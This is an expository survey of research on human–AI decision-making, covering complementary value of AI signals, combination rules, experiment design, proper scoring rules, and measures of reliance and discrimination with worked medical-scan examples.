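With the six-feature AI, the highlights beat both SHAP alone (p = 0.002) and no explanation (p = 0.010). With the four-feature AI, they gave the worst result of the three. The method is promising when the AI can add to what the person knows, but the experiment doesn't support using it everywhere. The experiment also had no group that saw arbitrary highlights, which would have been a useful check given the effect of random highlighting on the hotel reviews.

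The experiment's other hypothesis was that the AI with more complementary value would help people more. Across all explanation conditions, the average improvements with the two AIs were 6.24 and 5.96 points, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.555). With the four-feature AI, people's errors fell by about three times its complementary value, so most of that improvement must have come from correcting errors that an ideal agent could have corrected using people's first estimates alone, such as a habit of guessing too low. Any reasonably accurate AI would help with those errors, which is one likely reason the experiment found no significant difference.

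Guo and colleagues also looked at existing data from four tasks in which 1,088 people received AI advice. The task with the highest complementary value, identifying art, showed the largest improvement. But the task with the lowest, about cities, showed more improvement than one based on census data. Complementary value may help predict where AI advice will be useful, but four tasks are too few to tell.

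### When signals are worth more together

Decisions are an imperfect record of knowledge, since a person may know something and not act on it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, start from the knowledge itself. Let *H* be everything the person knows about the case, *A* the AI's signal, and v(·) the value of information. The marginal value of the AI's signal to that person is

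v(*A* | *H*) = v(*A*, *H*) − v(*H*)

This can be smaller or larger than v(*A*), the value of the AI's signal on its own. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call two signals *substitutes* if each is worth less once you have the other, and *complements* if each is worth more. A barometer reading and a cloudy sky are usually substitutes for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements, because rain is likely when the two are close, and neither figure alone shows how close they are.

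Amin and colleagues give a medical example of complements. A disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. They use separate evidence, so their flags are independent among the sick and among the healthy. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two raise it to 83.1%. If treatment makes sense only above 50%, each flag is useful only in combination with the other.

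Whether the flags are complements depends on the payoffs. Suppose treating a healthy patient loses one point. If treating a sick patient gains one point, treatment is worthwhile when the probability that the patient is sick is above 50%. If it gains 99 points, the threshold is 1%. The values below are in points per million patients.

| Treat above | v(*A*): AI's flag alone | v(*A*, *H*): both flags | v(*A* \| *H*): added by the AI |
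|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 390 | 390 |
| 1% | 59,310 | 70,210 | 10,900 |

At the lower threshold, one flag is enough to justify treatment, so the second is worth less than it would be alone. The same two signals are now substitutes. Chen and Waggoner asked whether any nontrivial signals are substitutes for every decision, and their answer is mostly no.

An analysis that checks one cue at a time can also miss complements. If the state depends on whether two coin flips match, neither flip is informative alone, but together they determine the state. The 2024 deepfake analysis therefore averaged each cue's contribution over all combinations with the other cues.

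At the other extreme, an AI that summarises an X-ray an expert has already read may add almost nothing for her, however useful it would be to a novice. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of v(*A* | *H*) to v(*A*) can take any value from zero upwards. An AI's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help a particular person. If the AI gets better at what she already does well, she may gain very little.

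They measure redundancy with an *overlap coefficient*, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. In their model, both form an estimate by averaging equally reliable pieces of evidence. Suppose each uses ten pieces and they have five in common, so the overlap is 0.5. The AI has five new pieces, but according to their formula its estimate is worth only as much to an ideal agent as three and a third. The AI's average mixes the new evidence with the old, and the agent cannot fully separate them. An explanation that reported the new evidence separately would recover the rest. (A real reader may also count the shared evidence twice.)

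### Why two good probabilities are not enough

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no sensible rule for combining a person's calibrated probability with an AI's is safe. Taking the average or following whoever is more confident therefore doesn't remove the need to measure all this.

Their theorem concerns yes-or-no questions on which only the number of correct answers matters. Two or more agents give calibrated probabilities, and a fixed rule with no random element turns these into an answer. Peng and colleagues call a rule *reliable* if it is never less accurate than the least accurate agent, whatever the situation. This is much less than complementarity requires. Yet the only reliable rules are those that always defer to the same agent, with an exception for cases where another agent is completely certain. (The rule may also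 break ties at exactly 50% in a fixed direction.)

A small example built in the way their proof suggests shows what goes wrong. A doctor and an AI give the probability of disease for 16 patients:

| Patients | Doctor | AI | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 25% | No |
| 12 | 80% | 100% | Yes |
| 1 | 100% | 25% | Yes |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. Of the 15 patients to whom the doctor gives an 80% chance of disease, 12 have it, as does one of the four to whom the AI gives 25%. Alone, the doctor gets 13 of the 16 patients right and the AI gets 15. Averaging their probabilities gives 52.5% for the first three patients, so this rule wrongly answers yes for them and gets 13 right overall. Following the more confident of the two also gets 13 right. If 16 more patients are added with the roles reversed, the doctor and the AI each get 28 of the 32 right alone, while each rule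 gets 26.

The doctor's 80% is correct on average over all the patients who receive it, but none of those to whom the AI gives 25% has the disease. Someone with records of how often each *pair* of probabilities goes with disease would know this and could get all 32 right. These records describe the joint distribution of the two predictions and the truth, which calibration does not determine. The table of disputed scans in the running example contains the same kind of information, since it shows who tends to be right when the doctor and the AI disagree. A pilot can supply this information by recording the AI's answer, the person's decision and the true outcome for each case.

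Another way to avoid the problem is to assume that errors are independent. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that a majority is more accurate than a single juror if each juror is right more than half the time and they err independently. Peng and colleagues point out that nobody can generally guarantee that a person and an AI err independently. Their theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that every rule of this kind fails in some case, not that averaging usually fails. If the payoff is squared error instead of the number of correct answers, averaging is never worse than the worst agent. The theorem also does not obviously extend to questions with more than two answers.

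Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a case between full knowledge of the joint distribution and none. A scientist can cheaply ask a language model to predict the results of many experiments and compare its predictions with her own. Running the experiments to see who was right is expensive. She therefore knows how the two sets of predictions relate to each other but is unsure how the AI's relate to the truth. In their main model, where errors follow a normal distribution and the payoff is based on squared error, she can be sure of gaining from the AI exactly when

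γ < δ × (share of the variance in her predictions that is error)

Here γ is the highest covariance between her errors and the AI's that she considers possible, and δ is the lowest covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth. If the errors are negatively correlated, any positive δ is enough to guarantee a gain. If they are positively correlated, the AI has to be better or the scientist worse, so an expert who makes few errors has the most trouble finding a guaranteed gain. If she knew the joint distribution, any information in the AI's prediction that was not already in her own would help.

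Positive correlation between human and model errors seems to be common. Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and a smaller version of it, though newer models have since overtaken both. The errors had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. A contrarian prompt, which asked the model to argue against the obvious answer, reduced these to 0.50 and −0.34. No other prompt they tried made either correlation negative. On the social science experiments, recalibrating the human forecasts cut their mean squared error from 0.0104 to 0.0052. Adding the model's forecasts reduced it only to 0.0051, or 0.0049 with the contrarian prompt.

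## Testing an explanation on people

A pilot can show that people leave useful information unused, but testing whether an explanation gets them to use it requires an experiment. In the basic design, researchers show the explanation to a randomly chosen half of the participants and compare the two groups' scores. How to interpret the difference depends heavily on what the participants knew when they made their choices.

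### What participants need to know

Suppose a doctor in such an experiment follows the AI on a blurred scan. This is a mistake in the running example, because the AI is right on only 30% of the disputed blurred scans. But if nobody told her that, she may have made the best decision she could. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if an ideal agent could have worked out a better one from the same instructions and displays.

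Participants therefore need to know the possible states and actions, and how many points each action earns in each state. Unless the display gives them the posterior, they also need the prior and enough information about the signals to work it out. For the scans, the researchers could say that each correct answer earns one point, and that the AI is right in 80% of disputes over clear scans and 30% of disputes over blurred ones. If the signals are too complicated to describe this way, the researchers could show participants a sample of past cases with the true outcomes. The benchmark should then assume an agent who learned from the same sample.

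The analysis also has to use the scoring rule the participants were given, and it should compare their scores with the best attainable score. For the scans, the best attainable score is 76 out of 100, so a doctor who gets 74 right has almost no room to improve.

Hullman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary experiment on booking flights. An AI predicts whether each flight will be late and displays its confidence. Participants know that the AI is 80% accurate but not how often flights are late. Those who also see explanations follow wrong advice more often, and the experimenters conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. But the instructions don't give participants enough information to work out the probability of a delay. For example, the AI might have 80% confidence in its predictions for 100 flights, and be right about 42 of the 60 it predicts will be late (70%) and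 38 of the 40 it predicts will be on time (95%). Its confidence is calibrated over the 100 flights, but a participant who sees "late, 80%" should believe the probability of a delay is 70%.

To see how common such gaps are, Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them the task had a right answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition. Another four described their instructions too vaguely to tell. Only 7 of the 39 analysed the answers with the same scoring rule that determined participants' pay. At least 14 paid everyone the same amount regardless of their answers, which gave participants no financial reason to answer well.

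These studies are several years old, and practice may have improved. The criteria also apply only to claims about error. Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomized experiment can show that a display raised accuracy even if the instructions were incomplete. The pooled results are therefore still good evidence that explanations rarely help much, but they do not show that participants used them badly.

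Some researchers deliberately leave instructions vague, because doctors in a hospital don't receive a table of the AI's error rates either. Hullman and colleagues reply that participants then fill the gaps with their own guesses, so each of them solves a different problem, and there is no reason to expect this mix of problems to resemble what doctors face in a hospital. This seems right for diagnosing errors, but complete instructions also have a drawback. A doctor who knows the 80% and 30% figures may score 76 without any explanation, which leaves the explanation nothing to add. A hospital that does not plan to give its doctors those figures would also want to know how the explanation works without them.

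### Asking for beliefs

Researchers can learn little about what went wrong from a person's choice alone. A doctor who follows the AI on a blurred scan may have trusted it too much from the start (Hullman and colleagues call this *prior loss*) or failed to notice the blur (*receiver loss*). She may have noticed the blur but not lowered her trust enough (*updating loss*). Or she may have reached the right probability and still picked the wrong action, perhaps because she was tired (*optimization loss*).

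Asking her how likely the AI is to be right helps to separate these. If she says 30% and follows the AI anyway, she has the right belief but is failing to act on it. If she says 80%, her belief was already wrong before she made the decision, and the researchers could ask whether she thinks the scan is blurred. These diagnoses assume that she understood the task.

Participants also need a reason to report their beliefs honestly. Suppose a doctor reports a probability *p* that the AI is right, and earns *p* points if it is and 1 − *p* if it isn't. A doctor who believes this probability is 80% expects to earn 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, which is highest when she reports 100%. Researchers who used this rule would conclude that doctors were overconfident when the doctors were only responding to the payment.

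A *proper scoring rule* is one under which nobody can expect to do better than by reporting her true belief. Researchers can turn the payoffs of any decision problem into such a rule:

1. The participant reports a probability for each state.
2. The researcher finds the action with the highest expected payoff for someone who holds that belief.
3. The participant receives the payoff of that action in the true state.

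In symbols, if S(*a*, *s*) is the payoff of action *a* in state *s*, and *a*\*(*p*) is the best action for someone with belief *p*, the new rule is

Ŝ(*p*, *s*) = S(*a*\*(*p*), *s*)

In the biopsy example, holding off was worth 0.5 whether or not the patient had the disease. A report above 50% therefore counts as ordering the biopsy, and earns 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. A report below 50% earns 0.5 either way. The physician who has seen a shadow on the radiograph believes the probability of disease is 75%. Reporting 75% earns her 0.75 points on average, while reporting 40% earns her 0.5. She has no reason to misreport, because the rule already picks the best action for the probability she reports.

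But she would also expect 0.75 points if she reported 99%, so researchers can't tell exactly what she believes from her report under this rule. To learn her exact belief, they need a *strictly* proper rule, under which her true belief is the only best report. One example is the quadratic rule, which subtracts the squared difference between the report and the truth (1 for disease, 0 for no disease). The physician's expected penalty is then 0.188 if she reports 75% and 0.245 if she reports 99%. Once researchers know her exact belief, they can calculate what she would have earned by acting on it under the original payoffs.

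### Behavioral value

Guo and colleagues define the *behavioral value* of an explanation as the causal effect of showing it to people. If B is the average payoff that people actually achieve,

behavioral value = B(with explanation) − B(without explanation)

Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups. Both groups see the case and the AI's answer, but only one also sees the explanation. Researchers usually estimate the explanation's effect with a regression that accounts for differences between participants and for the order of the cases.

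Behavioral value is hard to interpret without the theoretic and complementary values. Here is how three doctors might respond to an explanation of the AI's answers on the 100 disputed scans:

| Without explanation | Score | With explanation | Score | Behavioral value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows AI on 70% of scans, clear or blurred | 54 | Follows AI on 90% of clear and 40% of blurred scans | 66 | 12 |
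| Never follows AI | 40 | Always follows AI | 60 | 20 |
| Follows AI on clear scans only | 76 | Always follows AI | 60 | −16 |

The theoretic value is 16, so the first doctor seems to have captured three quarters of it. But half of her gain only brought her up to the baseline of 60.

The second doctor gains the most, more than the theoretic value, even though she still treats every scan alike. Guo and colleagues consider a behavioral value above the theoretic value a sign of poor task design, because just telling participants the prior could have improved their decisions. Adding a group that learns only that the AI is right in 60% of disagreements would show how much of the gain came from the explanation.

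The third doctor, whose complementary value was already 0, does worse with the explanation. A signal that adds nothing may still persuade a person, though an ideal agent would ignore it.

A behavioral value near zero means that people failed to extract the information if the complementary value was large, or that there was little to extract if it was small. The experiment must also be large enough to detect the possible gain, and Hullman and colleagues recommend checking this with a simulation beforehand. Researchers need about 130 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 76% at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise from 60% to 62%, they need about 9,300 per group.

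### Deceptive hotel reviews

An early experiment shows how a real gain can mislead. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Their data contained 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews and 800 fakes written by paid workers. A simple model based on word counts classified 87% of the 320 test reviews correctly. Each condition had 80 Mechanical Turk participants, who judged 20 reviews each.

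| Display | People correct |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| AI's answer | 61.9% |
| AI's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| AI's answer and heatmap | 72.5% |
| AI's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The heatmap shaded the ten words with the largest weights in the model, without showing which answer each word favoured. People did clearly better with either type of explanation than with the AI's answer alone. But one sentence about the AI's accuracy helped at least as much, and every group did worse than the 87% it would have achieved by always following the AI. People had little incentive to do so. Each correct answer earned a two-cent bonus, so always following the AI paid about 15 cents more over the whole task than guessing.

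In the 2026 reanalysis by Guo and colleagues, the gains from heatmaps (0.10) and similar reviews (0.08) were not much larger than the gain from heatmaps that shaded random words (0.07). (They write in the main text that LIME generated the non-random heatmaps, but the model's own weights determined which words were shaded.) Random shading cannot guide a reader to the informative parts of a review, so the gain from it needs another explanation.

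The likeliest one is that any shading made people follow the AI more often. Since people working alone were at chance and the AI was right 87% of the time, more agreement meant more correct answers. Someone who follows the AI on a share *t* of the reviews, picked at random, can expect an accuracy of

0.87*t* + 0.13(1 − *t*)

People who saw real heatmaps followed the AI on 78.7% of reviews. At that rate, the formula gives an expected accuracy of 71.2%, and they scored 72.5%. People who saw random heatmaps followed the AI on 73.4% of reviews, which gives an expected accuracy of 67.3%, and they scored about 69%. The amount of agreement alone therefore accounts for almost all of their accuracy, and there is little sign that the real heatmaps helped people spot the AI's mistakes. People followed correct advice somewhat more often than incorrect advice in every condition, but the difference was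 significant in only two of the five, including the random heatmap condition but not the real one.

Lai and Tan found that people followed the AI significantly more often with real heatmaps than with random ones, and concluded that people got something from the model's weights beyond a placebo effect. That is possible, but sensible-looking highlights may also just make an AI seem more competent. Trust rose easily in their study. Participants followed the AI more when falsely told that it was only 50% accurate than when they saw no accuracy figure, though this effect disappeared when the message added that the AI was "correct 5 out of 10 times".

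Experiments on highlighting should therefore include a condition with random highlights, which serves the same purpose as a placebo in a drug trial. Without that condition, a gain of 10 points would have looked like proof that the explanation conveyed useful information.

### When the AI is no better than the person

Following the AI more often improves decisions only if the AI is more accurate than the person. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier experiments showing a benefit from explanations had all used an AI that did better alone than the human-AI pair. They therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews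 and 65% of the LSAT questions. About 100 people took part in each condition, and they learned the right answer after every question.

In the study by Bansal and colleagues, the control group saw the AI's confidence as well as its answer, which made for a stronger comparison than the answer alone. For the reviews, some participants saw highlighted words supporting the AI's answer, and others saw words supporting both answers in different colours. An adaptive version highlighted words for both answers only when the AI's confidence was low. For the LSAT, one of the researchers wrote short arguments based on a preparation book.

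The pairs achieved complementarity on all three tasks, but the explanations did not add to it. On beer reviews, for example, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when highlights for the AI's answer were added. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations for the AI's answer helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. This pattern did not appear on the book reviews, perhaps because people could easily catch the AI's mistakes there.

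Better explanations did not change this. For the reviews, adaptive highlights chosen by one of the researchers worked no better than those the AI generated. Still, 70% of participants who saw the researcher's highlights on beer reviews said the AI's assistance was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

The 2026 reanalysis covers the book and beer reviews but not the LSAT. Highlighting both sides of the beer reviews was the only condition whose behavioral value clearly differed from zero, and it made people's decisions slightly worse (−0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.03 to −0.01). Guo and colleagues say one could have predicted the lack of improvement from the low complementary value.

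This prediction also requires that changing how often people follow the AI would do little for accuracy, because a low complementary value rules out only gains from new information. Such a change could help only a little with the beer and book reviews, where person and AI were about equally good, but it could help a great deal with the hotel reviews. Random highlights gave people no useful information about the hotel reviews either, yet they raised accuracy by 7 points.

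Neither experiment fully meets the criteria of Hullman and colleagues. They judged that Bansal and colleagues gave participants enough information, and that Lai and Tan did so in only some conditions. Both teams analysed the results with a different rule from the one they used for payment. Bansal and colleagues paid five cents per correct review, plus 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or a dollar for accuracy above 95%. A participant on track for 88% accuracy could gain by taking risks that lowered her expected number of correct answers, which would look like poor judgment in an analysis of average accuracy. The bonuses are unlikely to be the reason the explanations failed, since they were the same in every condition.

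More recent explanations have done better on the LSAT. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reused the human-written arguments and compared them with explanations by ChatGPT-5, on questions chosen so that the AI was right on 60% of them. People who saw the ChatGPT-5 explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 55.5% for those who saw the human-written arguments, 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer and 47.0% for those who saw its answer with probabilities. Each group had only 20 people, but the differences are large and statistically significant. The old LSAT result therefore reflects those particular arguments more than explanations in general.

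Cohen and colleagues did not see the same benefit on visual puzzles. In one study, 27 people answered each puzzle before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, while their confidence rose only after the explanation. The explanation always came last, so the study does not give a randomized estimate of behavioral value. But in a separate experiment that randomly assigned 100 people to different displays, explanations also produced no significant gain over the AI's answer alone.

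### Detecting toxic training data

The same method applies when the decision is about the AI itself. Guo and colleagues set up an audit in which the judge had to decide whether a language model's training data had included toxic comments. They trained one model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test text, they picked one of the models at random to continue it. The judge saw the text and its continuation, and scored one point for a correct verdict.

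The explanations came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second neural network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, wrote a description of each feature based on texts that activated it. The judge saw descriptions of one to five of the most important features.

The value of these descriptions to an ideal agent rose up to three features and then levelled off. By that point the features alone supplied about 96% of the theoretic value, so the agent hardly needed the text. The behavioral value was much lower, at 0.00 with one or two features, 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five (0.03 to 0.05).

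No people took part in this experiment. Qwen3-14B wrote the descriptions and was also the judge, so the behavioral values measure how one language model responded to its own descriptions. People might gain more or less from the descriptions than the model did.

Guo and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two values that the judge missed much of the available information, and they suggest training as a remedy. The fourth and fifth features improved the verdicts even though they gave an ideal agent almost no new information. A judge who overlooks some of the evidence may benefit from seeing it again in another form.

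The gap may also have a simpler cause in the prompt, which did not say that half the cases came from the toxic model. It also asked whether the model was "toxic/harmful", which is not quite the same as whether its training data were toxic. Hullman uses this audit to argue that a judge needs to know at least the actions, the states, the scoring rule and the prior. By that standard, we cannot attribute the shortfall to poor use of the features. The rise from one feature to five is more reliable, because the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

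## Better discrimination or shifted trust

An explanation can raise a doctor's score in two ways. It can help her pick out the scans on which the AI is right, or it can make her follow the AI more often on every kind of scan, as the random shading of hotel reviews seems to have done. A hospital needs to know which effect it is getting, because trusting the AI more on every kind of scan will lower her score if the AI is less accurate than she is.

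### Accepting right advice, rejecting wrong advice

Many researchers call reliance on an AI "appropriate" if people accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and ten of them used this definition directly. Under it, accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Someone who independently makes the same mistake as the AI is therefore counted as over-relying on it, even if she ignored its advice. Ten other experiments avoided this problem by using only cases where exactly one of the two, the person's first answer or the AI's answer, was right. They measured how often people who were wrong switched to the AI's right answer, and how often people who were right kept their answer despite wrong advice.

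Both versions still score a decision by its outcome. In the scan example, the ideal agent accepts wrong advice on 12 clear scans and rejects right advice on 12 blurred ones. Both versions would classify this as over-reliance and under-reliance, respectively, although nobody with the same information could do better.

In their 2024 paper on measuring reliance, Guo and colleagues point out that the usual definition can also contradict itself. If people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, it seems they should have followed the AI more. Yet in several such experiments, most of the errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they should have followed it less. The same conflict arises for the doctor who follows the AI on 70% of the disputed scans, whether clear or blurred. She accepts wrong advice 28 times and rejects right advice 18 times, so she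 seems too trusting, yet her score would rise from 54 to 60 if she always followed the AI.

A language model's sources can mislead physicians. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians dermatology questions. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own answers. When physicians had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they found no source supportive, but in only 8 of 23 if they found at least one. Chanda and colleagues describe this as a safety risk.

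However, in another 121 cases with a seemingly supportive source, the model was right and the physician had been wrong. So when only one of the two was right, it was the model in 121 of 144 cases (84%). A physician who knew nothing else about these cases should have followed the model in all of them, including the 23 where it was wrong. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 101. Even when they found no source supportive, the model was right in 50 of 75 such disagreements, while the physicians ended up with the right answer in 40. If all errors are equally serious, the physicians trusted the model too little. It would be better to catch the wrong answers that come with convincing citations, but the study does not show that the physicians had the information to do so.

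### Splitting the loss in two

Guo and colleagues separate how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses the cases. They define the *reliance level* as the probability that she follows the AI given that the two disagree:

γ = P(follows AI | AI and person disagree)

The *appropriate reliance level* is that of the ideal agent, which is 60% for the scans.

They then ask how well an ideal agent could do if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the person does. This agent ranks the disputed cases by how much better the AI is expected to do than the person, follows the AI on the highest-ranked cases until it reaches that quota, and keeps the person's answer on the rest. With a quota of 70 scans, it follows the AI on all 60 clear scans and 10 blurred ones, and gets 48 of the clear scans and 3 of the blurred ones right. It keeps the doctor's answer on the other 30 blurred scans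 and gets 21 right, for a total of 72.

Let R be the rational benchmark (76), R(γ) this constrained benchmark, B the person's actual score, and Δ the value of information (16). Then

*reliance loss* = (R − R(γ)) / Δ

*discrimination loss* = (R(γ) − B) / Δ

They add up to the gap between the person and the ideal agent, measured as a share of the points at stake. They can exceed 1 because people can score below the rational baseline.

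Suppose Doctor A works without an explanation. Doctors B and C behaved just like her until each saw a different explanation.

| Doctor | Follows AI on | Correct | Constrained benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 clear, 28 blurred | 54 | 72 | 0.25 | 1.125 |
| B | 54 clear, 36 blurred | 58 | 64 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| C | 54 clear, 16 blurred | 66 | 72 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

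Doctor C shows the result developers hope for. She follows the AI as often as before but is better at choosing which scans to follow it on, and she gains 12 points as a result.

Doctor B's discrimination loss is as low as Doctor C's, yet she follows the AI on 90% of clear scans and 90% of blurred ones, so she tells them apart no better than Doctor A does. Her loss is low because someone who follows the AI almost every time has few chances to pick the wrong cases. For doctors who ignore image quality, the discrimination loss at reliance level γ is 2.5γ up to 60% reliance and 3.75(1 − γ) above that. It peaks at 1.5 and is zero for a doctor who never or always follows the AI. The three doctors and this calculation are not from Guo and colleagues, but both follow from their definitions. Guo and colleagues do warn that trying to reduce one loss will probably change the other.

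A simple remedy is to compare each doctor with someone who follows the AI equally often but at random. At a reliance level of 70%, that person would get 54 right, the same as Doctor A. At 90%, they would get 58 right, the same as Doctor B. Doctor C scores 12 points more than the matching random follower, and the largest possible margin is 18.

Reliance loss can also be misleading. Doctor A's reliance level is above the appropriate 60%, but if she cut back to 60% and still couldn't tell the scans apart, her score would fall from 54 to 52. Doctor B moved further from the appropriate level and gained four points. A reliance level of 60% is a sensible target only for a doctor who can tell which scans to follow the AI on.

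### Hits and false alarms

Signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal from noise, offers another way to separate the two. *Beyond AI advice* applies it to disagreements with an AI. The *hit rate* H is how often a person follows the AI when it is right, and the *false-alarm rate* F is how often she follows it when it is wrong. Two numbers summarise these rates:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

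bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling right advice from wrong. A negative c means she tends to accept advice, and a positive c means she tends to reject it.

| Doctor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0 | −0.52 |
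| B | 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.28 |
| C | 80% | 55% | 0.72 | −0.48 |

This time Doctor B gets no credit for discrimination. Her explanation changed only her bias.

Sensitivity (d′) is an imperfect measure too, because its formula assumes that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, whereas image quality in the example takes only two values. The ideal agent never confuses clear and blurred scans and has a d′ of 1.37. If it had to follow the AI on 90% of scans, its d′ would drop to 0.71, about the same as that of Doctor C, who does confuse some scans. Reporting the hit and false-alarm rates along with d′ is therefore safer.

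The two rates determine accuracy once we know how good the person and the AI are alone. If their accuracies are p(H) and p(AI), the formula in *Beyond AI advice* is

accuracy = p(H) p(AI) + p(H) (1 − p(AI)) (1 − F) + (1 − p(H)) p(AI) H

The first term covers cases that the person and the AI both get right. The second covers cases where the person is right and rejects wrong advice, and the third covers cases where the person is wrong and accepts correct advice. The formula assumes a yes-or-no question, independent errors, and people who never change an answer the AI agrees with.

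If an explanation raises H and F by the same amount, the formula implies that accuracy changes by that amount times p(AI) − p(H). On the hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, making people ten percentage points more willing to accept advice, whether right or wrong, would raise accuracy by 3.6 points. On the book reviews, where the AI was right 84% of the time and people 88%, the same change would lower accuracy by 0.4 points. The fitted models in *Beyond AI advice* show the same pattern. People judging hotel reviews could have done much better just by taking more advice, while people judging book reviews already had a nearly neutral bias and needed to discriminate better.

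Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, people and AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases. The AI was right in about 21 of those 34 and wrong in about 13. People followed the AI in only 34% of the disagreements where it was right and rejected its advice in 80% of those where it was wrong. They therefore got about 17.5 of the 34 disputed cases right, while always following the AI would have given them 21.

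*Beyond AI advice* proposes a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which nobody has to judge the AI's advice. A person and the AI answer independently, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this method by pairing existing answers from people who had worked without AI. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall, though it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

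The paper attributes the advantage partly to people's poor discrimination between right and wrong advice, but the average rates suggest that bias matters more. The tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of disputes where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, which gives a d′ of 0.48. People who received advice had a d′ of 0.43, which is only slightly lower. The main difference is that the tiebreakers agreed with the AI far more often. This calculation is rough because averages over ten datasets can hide large differences between them.

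An AI can also shift how people judge the case itself. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used signal detection theory to compare different designs of decision support. Overall accuracy was similar, but designs built around a recommendation led people, including experts, to require less evidence before giving a positive answer. Comparing accuracy alone would have missed this shift, which could matter a lot if false positives and false negatives are not equally harmful.

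### How often and how well

The measures so far depend on what the person would have answered without the AI. Many workplaces don't record this, because the AI's answer appears together with the case. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out what can be learned from three figures that are usually available: the AI's accuracy p, the final accuracy, and *adherence* A, the share of all recommendations that the person ends up agreeing with. Unlike the reliance level, adherence includes cases where the person would have given the same answer without the AI.

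For yes-or-no questions, a given adherence allows a range of final accuracies:

lowest = |A + p − 1|

highest = 1 − |A − p|

If an AI is right 70% of the time and someone follows 70% of its recommendations, her own accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. It can reach 100% only if the share of recommendations she follows equals the AI's accuracy and every recommendation she rejects is wrong. If she cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, her expected accuracy is Ap + (1 − A)(1 − p), where A is the share she follows and p is the AI's accuracy. This formula accounted for most of the results on hotel reviews.

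A person who rejects too many of an AI's recommendations cannot beat the AI, however well she chooses which to reject. Her adherence, the share of recommendations she follows, must exceed 2p − 1, where p is the AI's accuracy. If the AI is 90% accurate, she must follow more than 80% of its recommendations. But in a small sample, people can beat the AI by luck. If an AI is right on seven of ten questions and someone follows seven of its answers at random, she has an 18% chance of outscoring it.

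Schoeffer and colleagues use a hypothetical experiment to show why you can't tell from accuracy alone how an explanation affected people's decisions. The AI is correct 70% of the time, and people without explanations follow half of its recommendations at random, which makes them 50% accurate. One explanation reduces adherence to 30%, but the recommendations people follow are all correct. Another raises adherence to 90%, but the recommendations people reject are all correct. Both explanations raise accuracy to 60%.

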